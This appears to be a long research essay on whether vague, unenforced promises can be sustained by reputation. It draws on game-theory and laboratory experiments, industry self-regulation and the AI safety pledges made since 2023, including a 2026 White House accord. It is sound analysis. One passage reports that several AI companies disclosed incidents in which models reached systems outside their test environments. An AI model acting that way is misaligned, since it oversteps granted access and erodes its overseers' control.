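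The followers' inattention kept cooperation going in this game, but with a voluntary commitment it would let a promisor avoid the suspicion that vague wording should raise. Suppose observers think a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If two in ten reliable companies and eight in ten unreliable ones would choose vague wording, a vague promise should lower the probability that the company is reliable from 50 to 20 per cent. An observer who ignores the wording would still estimate it at 50 per cent. The inference is weaker if reliable companies often have good reasons to be vague, such as cases they can't foresee. If six in ten of them would choose vague wording, the probability falls only to about 43 per cent.

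### Learning agents with different norms

Different readings of the same terms can prevent cooperation even when nobody wants an excuse to break them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with simple AI agents that learned to play games. Each agent was willing to cooperate, but some had learned different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit both players.

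In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose B or S, and get nothing in any round in which their choices differ. Suppose that if both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, and if both choose S, each gets 2. A player who wants the highest total chooses B, because the total is then 5 rather than 4. A player who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible chooses S, because that player then gets 2 rather than 1. Both principles are impartial, in that neither favours a player for being first or second. But if the players follow different principles, both get nothing, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

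Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen when two companies deploy negotiating systems they developed independently. Some agents used LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. Others used a learned form of tit for tat, with one plan for cooperating according to a chosen principle and another for punishing. These agents switched to punishment when they detected a departure from the cooperative plan.

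The agents played two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in both. They also played the B-or-S game and a second coin game, which had several reasonable ways to share the gains. In these games, separately trained agents that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse. The LOLA agents in the second coin game were an exception, because nearly all of them learned to favour equality and so their principles rarely differed.

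The tit-for-tat agents in that coin game disagreed in the same way as A and B did over "promptly". Both players had to step on a shared coin together to collect it, and one gained more from it than the other. The player who gained less could also collect another coin alone. An agent that cared about equality sometimes allowed this as compensation, while an agent that maximised the total treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them. Stastny and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, two agents that respond to any departure with permanent punishment can end up punishing each other forever, even though each follows a plan that is optimal under its own principle.

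Their remedy was to give an agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other's behaviour fits a different principle in the set. If it does, the agent picks a principle from the set again at random, and it punishes only behaviour it still considers cheating. In the B-or-S game, agents then failed to coordinate only if their sets had no principle in common. Cooperation in the second coin game also improved significantly when at least one agent was flexible.

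But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the example with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, suppose the first player accepts either principle and the second insists on equality. They will settle on S, and the first player gets 2 when it might have had 4. A person who judges a vague promise faces the same choice. If she punishes every departure from her own reading, she will sometimes punish an honest promisor who understood the words differently. If she accepts any reasonable reading, a promisor can always claim the one under which it has to do the least.

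These small systems played simple two-player games in which each agent knew exactly what the other stood to gain. The agents could not discuss which principle to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested training later agents to deliberate about this together and noted that agents might also need to settle disagreements about the facts.

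## Evidence on penalties for unclear breaches outside AI

Economists can measure in the laboratory how people choose between punishing an unclear breach and excusing it, because they know who really cooperated, how often the evidence was wrong and what each penalty cost. Researchers who study real pledges seldom have that information, but the parties making those pledges have much more at stake.

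### Overlooking the first offence

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chose whether to give up 2 points so that the other would gain more. In the main version, a computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, which is equivalent to a discount factor (δ) of 7/8.

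Two players who always meant to cooperate would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one accidental refusal in eight rounds, about the average length of a game. If players responded to a single refusal by never cooperating again, cooperation would therefore have broken down between most such pairs.

When the benefit was at least twice the cost, which makes cooperation a possible equilibrium, about six in ten players used strategies that overlooked a first refusal to cooperate. Many retaliated only after two or three refusals in a row. Players in these versions cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds. They cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which no equilibrium involves cooperation.

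The next table shows how play changed with the error rate when the benefit was four times the cost.

| Share of moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Players who still cooperated after a partner's first refusal | Players who resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| One in sixteen | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| One in eight | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players became much more tolerant when one move in sixteen went wrong, and cooperation held up. It fell only at the higher error rate.

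Tolerant plans also earned more when Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each plan against the mix of plans that people actually used. With one move in eight reversed and a benefit of four times the cost, a player who stopped cooperating for good after three bad rounds in a row earned 22 per cent more than one who stopped after the first. Even so, 23 per cent of players seemed to follow a plan of never cooperating, perhaps because they never tried cooperating for long enough to learn what it would earn them.

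A player whose partner forgives any single refusal can refuse in every other round without punishment. The analysis found no significant share of players doing this. It also found none who refused once at the start and then behaved well, although that would have earned slightly more than the best cooperative plan. A company that makes a pledge has more time than these players to study how much its critics will overlook, so it may sooner find ways to exploit that tolerance.

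FORRT's replication database records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016.

### Separate evidence about one partner

In the Harvard experiment, both players saw the same move, and the only doubt was whether the partner had meant it. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested what happens when each player sees separate evidence. They recruited 206 people at New York University for three versions of a prisoner's dilemma that had a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. In one version, players saw what their partner did. In another, both players saw the same readings of both actions, and each reading was wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the third, each player saw only a reading of the partner's action, with the same error rate. Any given pair of actions had the same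 average payoffs in all three versions.

The third group did better than expected under the theory of private monitoring, which suggests that it should have struggled. The results come mostly from the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect evidence | Shared readings | Separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
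| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad result | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Both players chose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Players with a plan that tolerates a bad result | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Players with separate readings cooperated as often as players who saw everything. They matched each other's actions a little less often than players with shared readings, but 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently.

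They seem to have managed this by keeping a rough score. About a fifth of the players with separate readings made choices that fitted a simple tally, which rises with each good reading, falls with each bad one and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the tally is below zero. Almost nobody used such a tally when the evidence was perfect. Scores of this kind also limited the damage from errors in the models of indirect reciprocity.

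Players trusted noisy readings less and reacted less strongly to bad ones, whereas the simplest belief-free strategy requires a stronger reaction when readings are less reliable. Under that strategy, the gap between cooperation after a good and a bad reading should have been about 29 percentage points with perfect evidence and 37 with noisy evidence. The actual gap was 35 points with perfect evidence, 25 with noisy shared readings and 30 with noisy separate ones. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in the published version of the paper, conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm that errors do to cooperation.

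The conditions were favourable, because players faced one partner at a time, knew the error rate, and saw after each game everything that had really happened. Larger groups did worse in an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, which Aoyagi and colleagues describe. People met a random member of their group each round, as in Kandori's model, where refusals spread from victim to victim. Each player saw exactly what the current partner did but nothing of what happened in other pairs. Cooperation failed in groups of 6 and 14, even where the theory allowed it. Apparently, people can judge one familiar partner on private evidence but have trouble keeping up a sanction that relies on strangers to continue it.

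### When punishment costs money

In these games, players punished a partner by ceasing to cooperate, which saved them the cost of cooperating. Boycotts and public campaigns, by contrast, burden the people who take part in them. Economists study this kind of penalty using public goods games, in which members of a group contribute to a shared project and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. When members see every contribution accurately, the ability to punish usually raises contributions a great deal.

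Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, tested whether punishment still works when group members are unsure who contributed. They put 192 people in Bonn, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. Each person had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total while the contributor had a net loss of 0.6. Members then received separate readings of what each of the others had given. Depending on the version, these were right 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time, and a wrong reading showed a random number. In most versions, a member could then spend one token to remove three from another member.

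Grechenig and colleagues found that people punished more often when the evidence was poor, although the researchers had expected them to hold back. With accurate readings of each other's contributions, group members punished on 13 per cent of the occasions when they could have. This rose to 18 per cent when readings were right nine times in ten, and to 25 per cent when they were right half the time, although the average penalty became slightly milder. At that level of accuracy, someone who contributed everything had an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of the three others would see a lower figure.

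When the readings were least accurate, punishment cost groups more than they gained from it. Groups that could punish contributed an average of 11.3 tokens per person, against 8.8 in groups that could not, and this difference could have been due to chance. The extra contributions were worth 1.5 tokens per person each round, but punishment cost 5.5, because each member spent about 1.4 tokens punishing others and lost 4.1 to punishment by others. Groups that could punish achieved only 10 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 44 per cent for groups that could not.

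When readings were right 90 per cent of the time, members contributed almost as much as they did with accurate readings. But in the last five rounds they achieved 44 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 69 per cent under accurate readings. With only twelve groups in each version, the statistical evidence for the difference in gains is weak (p = 0.07).

Wrongful punishment also discouraged the contributors the groups most needed. For each punishment point they received, members who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions were much the same at every level of accuracy, so people who were punished unfairly do not seem to have allowed for honest mistakes.

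Ten rounds may be too few for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its early costs. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore ran the game for fifty, with 339 people in groups of three at the University of New South Wales. Each member contributed all 20 tokens or none, and the whole group saw the same record of contributions. In half of the versions, this record wrongly showed 10 per cent of contributions as missing, though it never showed a contribution that had not been made. Even if everyone in a group contributed, the record in these versions would list at least one member as a non-contributor in 27 per cent of rounds.

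| Penalty available | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, faulty record | Earnings, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary (1 token removes 3) | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe (1 token removes 6) | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When the record was accurate, average earnings rose with the severity of the penalty. When it was faulty, people earned less with an ordinary penalty than with none, and the loss did not shrink in later rounds. This loss is not statistically significant when the groups are compared directly, but it is in a regression on individual rounds. Groups with the severe penalty earned more than groups with the ordinary one because contributions rose close to the maximum, but they earned about the same as groups that could not punish.

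Contributors gave less after being punished, but the reduction was smaller if the record had wrongly listed them as giving nothing. They could probably see the entry and understand why others had punished them. When each observer judges separately, an honest promisor has no such entry to explain the punishment, which is one reason to favour shared records.

Groups can also limit wrongful punishment by changing who decides. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, let members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether records were accurate or faulty, mainly because it reduced the punishment of cooperators. Giving one person the power to punish is less effective. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates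 perverse punishment*, found that a single punisher stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not raise cooperation.

People with no stake in the outcome may weigh doubt more carefully. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, one participant could take money from another, and a third decided whether to punish. The quality of the evidence affected that decision, but the size of the harm and of the penalty did not. Members of the Bonn groups were judging people whose contributions affected their own earnings. This may be why doubt restrained them less, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

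### Responsible Care

Outside the laboratory, one of the best-known voluntary commitments without a penalty is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's American trade association adopted it after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow its codes on safety, health and pollution. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that these codes appeared in industries the public distrusted or considered unsafe.

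Companies in such an industry share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company can therefore join for the good reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others, much like a firm whose conduct is reported only in a bulletin about the whole group. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified such collective-action problems in the programme.

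King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions American factories must report to the government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their size and line of business. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry body, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

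Anyone could look up a factory's emissions, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was following the codes, because the programme relied on members' own assessments. The association did not impose explicit sanctions on members that fell short. The comparison is informative because it covers members and non-members over the same years. But companies chose whether to join, and those with the most to fix may have had the most reason to do so. The study therefore shows that membership was a poor guide to improvement, but it does not establish that the programme slowed any company's progress.

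The evidence on Responsible Care also can't separate the effect of having no sanctions from the effect of a loosely defined promise. The book *Voluntary Codes* quotes a description of Responsible Care as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", alongside detailed codes of practice. It also says that Responsible Care programmes varied in rigour from country to country, and that many national associations did not require their members to take part. Two people who trusted the label could therefore have expected quite different conduct.

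The industry tightened the programme after the criticism. An industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve. He thinks effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, along with clear and impartial checks on compliance.

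### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

A corporate emissions target is usually more precise than a code of conduct because it names a percentage and a year, so the company either meets it or doesn't. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. About 9 per cent missed their targets, and another 31 per cent stopped reporting on them before anyone could tell whether they had met them.

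Fewer than one company in ten had an announced failure, but the share that fell short would be 40 per cent if all the companies that went silent had also failed. The promises in these cases were clear, but the companies controlled the evidence of whether they had kept them.

Jiang and colleagues detected no penalty for the known failures. They found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals about the environment. When companies had first announced the same targets, media coverage and environmental ratings had improved. The same kinds of observers could react on both occasions, so the contrast suggests that they rewarded the promise and then did not follow it up. Many may not have known about the failures, however, so the study provides little evidence of how they would have reacted if they had known and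 argued over them.

### Breaches of the Paris Agreement

Survey experiments can remove the problem of awareness by telling respondents what happened. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) used national samples in the United States and randomly varied what respondents read about a country's compliance with the Paris Agreement and whether foreign governments had criticised that country. The agreement relies on social pressure because no court or agency can punish a country for missing its emissions target.

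Foreign criticism increased support for keeping to the agreement. It did so most when the country had partly complied, and less when it had done nothing or had fully met its obligations. Ambiguous conduct therefore did not protect a government from criticism. But a government that had partly complied could reduce the effect by answering its critics, much like the company that campaigned against an accusation in the earlier example.

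Democrats responded to foreign criticism more than Republicans did, so people who read the same account of the same conduct can differ over how much it should count. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from adversaries.

Random assignment makes these results stronger causal evidence than the studies of companies. But the penalty is only a change in what people tell a pollster. Respondents give up nothing by disapproving, and a government may ignore their disapproval if voters care more about something else.

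### How much reputation can do for treaties

Legal scholars disagree about whether such disapproval gives states a reason to keep their word. Andrew Guzman makes the main case that it does, arguing in *How International Law Works* (2008) that states comply out of concern for reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. In his account, when a state breaks one agreement, others demand more or offer less in the next. In an earlier article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), Guzman wrote that the size of this loss depends on how serious the violation was, why the state committed it, how many others know about it, and how clear the commitment and the violation were. Ambiguity therefore weakens the sanction in his theory.

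In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, George Downs and Michael Jones (2002) object that a state does not have a single reputation. When a government misses an environmental target because its economy is in trouble, other states learn something about how it weighs that target against jobs, but its military allies learn little about whether it would defend them. Downs and Jones argue that other states have reason to trust the offender less only on agreements that are difficult to comply with for similar reasons and that it values no more than the one it broke. Guzman accepts that a state's reputation can differ between issues, but thinks observers can still learn something from its conduct in one area about how it will act in others.

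Rachel Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, asks whose reputation a breach damages. If other countries blame the government of the day, its successor can take office with its reputation intact, but if they blame the state, the leaders who gain from a breach may have left office before the state's reputation suffers. Observers can also disagree about what to infer from a breach, since a state may break a legal rule for reasons that some of its partners approve of.

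These objections compound one another. In the running game, suppose a breach matters in only one of a state's four equally valuable areas of cooperation, and only half of its partners there consider it a breach. The state then loses one eighth of its future cooperation and keeps the promise only if δ is at least 0.8. A state that expects to last and values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's would comply. But a government that discounts at the same rate and has a 75 per cent chance of still being in office next year has a δ of about 0.71, so it would break the promise.

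Grechenig and colleagues connect their experiment to international law. Treaties often carry mild sanctions or none and require states to report information, which makes sense if states expect to judge one another on poor evidence. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the state that claimed self-defence. Such rules reduce wrongful retaliation, but they make it easier for a state to escape punishment for a breach nobody can prove.

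### Telling ambiguity from weak enforcement

A sanction can fail even when everyone agrees that a breach occurred. Sousa (2010) ran a public goods game in which members could punish one another, but the penalties often did not take effect. When penalties rarely took effect, the option to punish no longer raised cooperation. Responsible Care and the expired emissions targets look more like this game than like the experiments with faulty readings. These two cases show that promises have little effect if nobody checks them or reacts to failure, but not how much less effect they would have if observers disagreed about whether a breach occurred.

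The experiments in Bonn and Sydney isolate the effect of doubt about the facts, because the researchers changed the accuracy of the evidence but not the available penalties. The New York experiment also separates judging alone from judging together. Tingley and Tomz's study comes closest to a public dispute, because its respondents read a defence as well as an accusation. The debate about states gives reasons to expect reputations to be narrow and contested, but does not measure how narrow they are.

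None of these studies varied the precision of a promise's wording while holding conduct and evidence fixed. Players in the laboratory always knew what counted as cooperation and were unsure only whether it had taken place. The findings on tolerance and wrongful punishment therefore apply most directly to disputes about what a promisor did or what a test result shows. Applying them to disputes over a word such as "adequate" requires assuming that people treat doubt about meaning as they treat doubt about facts.

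## What AI companies have pledged and how far readers agree on compliance

Since 2023, AI companies have made public safety pledges, most of them in general terms and with no penalty for a breach. Two researchers have separately judged whether companies kept one of these pledges, so we can estimate how often careful readers of the same text agree.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies and reproduced the main passages of the three-page text. The table quotes a few words from each commitment.

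| Subject | Words from the text |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) | "give significant attention to" a list of risks |
| Sharing information about risks | "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | "an appropriately secure environment" |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | "bounties systems, contests, or prizes" |
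| Marking AI-generated sound and images | "develop robust mechanisms" |
| Public reports on each model | "significant limitations in performance" |
| Research on risks to society | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" |
| Wider benefits | "help meet society's greatest challenges" |

Most of these pledges are standards, so readers have to decide afterwards how much attention was significant or which environment was secure enough. The companies also promised to work on "protecting children". Wang and colleagues point out that this could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images of children or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company might do one without the other.

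Readers can disagree about which models the promises cover. In July 2023 the commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When the second group signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. If a company a year behind its rivals released its strongest model yet without outside testing, it would break the September commitments but not the July ones, which wouldn't cover that model.

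The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments. Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The other seven included xAI, the French company Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

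Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

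This is a stronger promise than anything in the White House text, because it can require a company to stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Observers judging whether a company has broken its framework can disagree about what the threshold means, whether the test results show that the model reached it, and whether the safeguards were adequate.

Readers can judge much more easily whether a company has published a framework at all. The companies had promised to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

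### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California turned part of this promise into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can sue those that don't for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

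For these companies, the framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including thresholds and safeguards, but the company still decides where to set the thresholds and how precisely to describe them. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. A court ruling might matter more because it would give customers, employees and investors a shared verdict to act on, as the public auditor did in the earlier example of firms B and C. However, if a company is liable for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to write it loosely.

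### The White House Accord of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the time for review from 90 days to 30. In August the government met the leading developers and produced a framework for these reviews but did not publish the rules, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

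The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is at least public. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which fits on one page. Each company agreed to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

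1. "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
2. an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls separately
4. an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work and receive the reports

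The Accord carries no penalty for a breach. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

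Readers could disagree about whether a company had broken the promise about hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents before signing in which models reached systems outside their test environments. If this happened again at a company with good controls, a strict reader would call it a breach because the company promised to ensure that its models did not do such things, while a lenient reader would say that the company promised robust controls and had them. They might also disagree about whose intentions count if a user told the model to enter a system without the owner's permission.

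An audit may not settle such questions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, which could bring their interpretations closer together. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

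It's also unclear which companies the Accord covers. It refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", a much larger group than the six that signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting without signing. Customers may expect Microsoft and AMD to follow the Accord too, but neither company has promised to.

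Some of the promises became easier to check on 3 December, when officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. Observers should easily agree on whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but they may still disagree about whether the auditor is independent or the standards are high enough.

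Existing law may also give the promises some force. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation is separate from the Accord, but a company that falsely told customers it was complying with it might face a similar one.

Governments also make unenforceable promises about AI, sometimes without writing them down. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after their talks contained this agreement. A general who approves each target is involved in the decision, and perhaps so is one who switches on a system that picks its own targets. Without a written text, other countries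 can't tell whether the presidents meant to allow both.

### Two readers of the same promise

Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, using only information the companies themselves released by the end of 2024 and excluding leaks and press reports.

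Two of the four researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases (75.6 per cent). When they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording in the commitments as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies published.

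Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, since two people who guess at random on a yes-or-no question agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Wang and colleagues do not report it, but we can estimate it from their final scores, which awarded a point in 53.3 per cent of cases. If both scorers gave points at about that rate, they would agree by chance with probability

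0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.50,

so kappa is roughly

(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51.

The scorers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers often call a value between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate. The estimate would change little unless one scorer was much more generous than the other.

The scorers probably agreed less often on the harder questions. At least 14 of the 16 companies satisfied each of seven indicators, and at most three satisfied each of another five. These twelve indicators cover 192 judgements, many of which must have been easy. If the scorers agreed on all 192, they agreed on only 59 per cent of the other 288, not much better than tossing a coin. Complete agreement on the twelve is an extreme assumption, because they include some vague promises, such as empowering trust and safety teams, so the true figure is probably between 59 and 76 per cent.

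Two observers agree 75.6 per cent of the time if each is right about 86 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. In the earlier example, firms B and C separately decide whether to suspend dealings with A. At that accuracy, they would be willing to act on what they saw only if A broke its promise at least 14 per cent of the time. This comparison assumes that each question has a right answer, which may not be true of a promise as broad as "advancing privacy".

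People with a stake in the answer would probably agree less often than these two scorers did. The scorers were colleagues who used the same documents and refined their criteria together when they disagreed. They sometimes rejected a company's own account of its conduct. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

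### What the scores can and cannot prove

After their discussions, Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average score of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but none had satisfied the indicator about helping citizens understand the technology.

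A score of zero on an indicator means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept that part of its promise, which does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A company that kept all its promises but publicly documented only half of them would score 50 per cent, close to the actual average. If customers treated every zero as a breach, the false alarm rate could be very high.

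Some scores are probably too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies also received full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images even though they made no models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the average for the remaining judgements falls from 53 to 50 per cent.

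The paper also gives two different averages for the protection of model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The gap comes from a single company, Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed charts give it full marks. The average is 16.7 per cent if Palantir is counted as zero and 22.9 per cent if it is counted as 100. Both averages are low, but a customer checking whether Palantir had kept this promise would find opposite answers in the same paper. The overall average also varies slightly, since the abstract of Wang and colleagues' published version gives 52 per cent.

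### Grading frameworks and companies

Researchers have also assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

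These scores measure what a company wrote, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what it did. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly or ignore a strong one. Low scores are understandable in such a young field, though a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent. The more serious problem for reputational sanctions is that many commitments in the frameworks are too vague for a reader to predict what the company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

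The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, which run from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

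| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | no |

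The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They also criticised leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.0 could mean that all seven gave a company a C, or that three gave it an A, three gave it an F and one gave it a C. A published average gives customers a common signal to act on, but it can hide the same kind of disagreement that Wang and colleagues reported.

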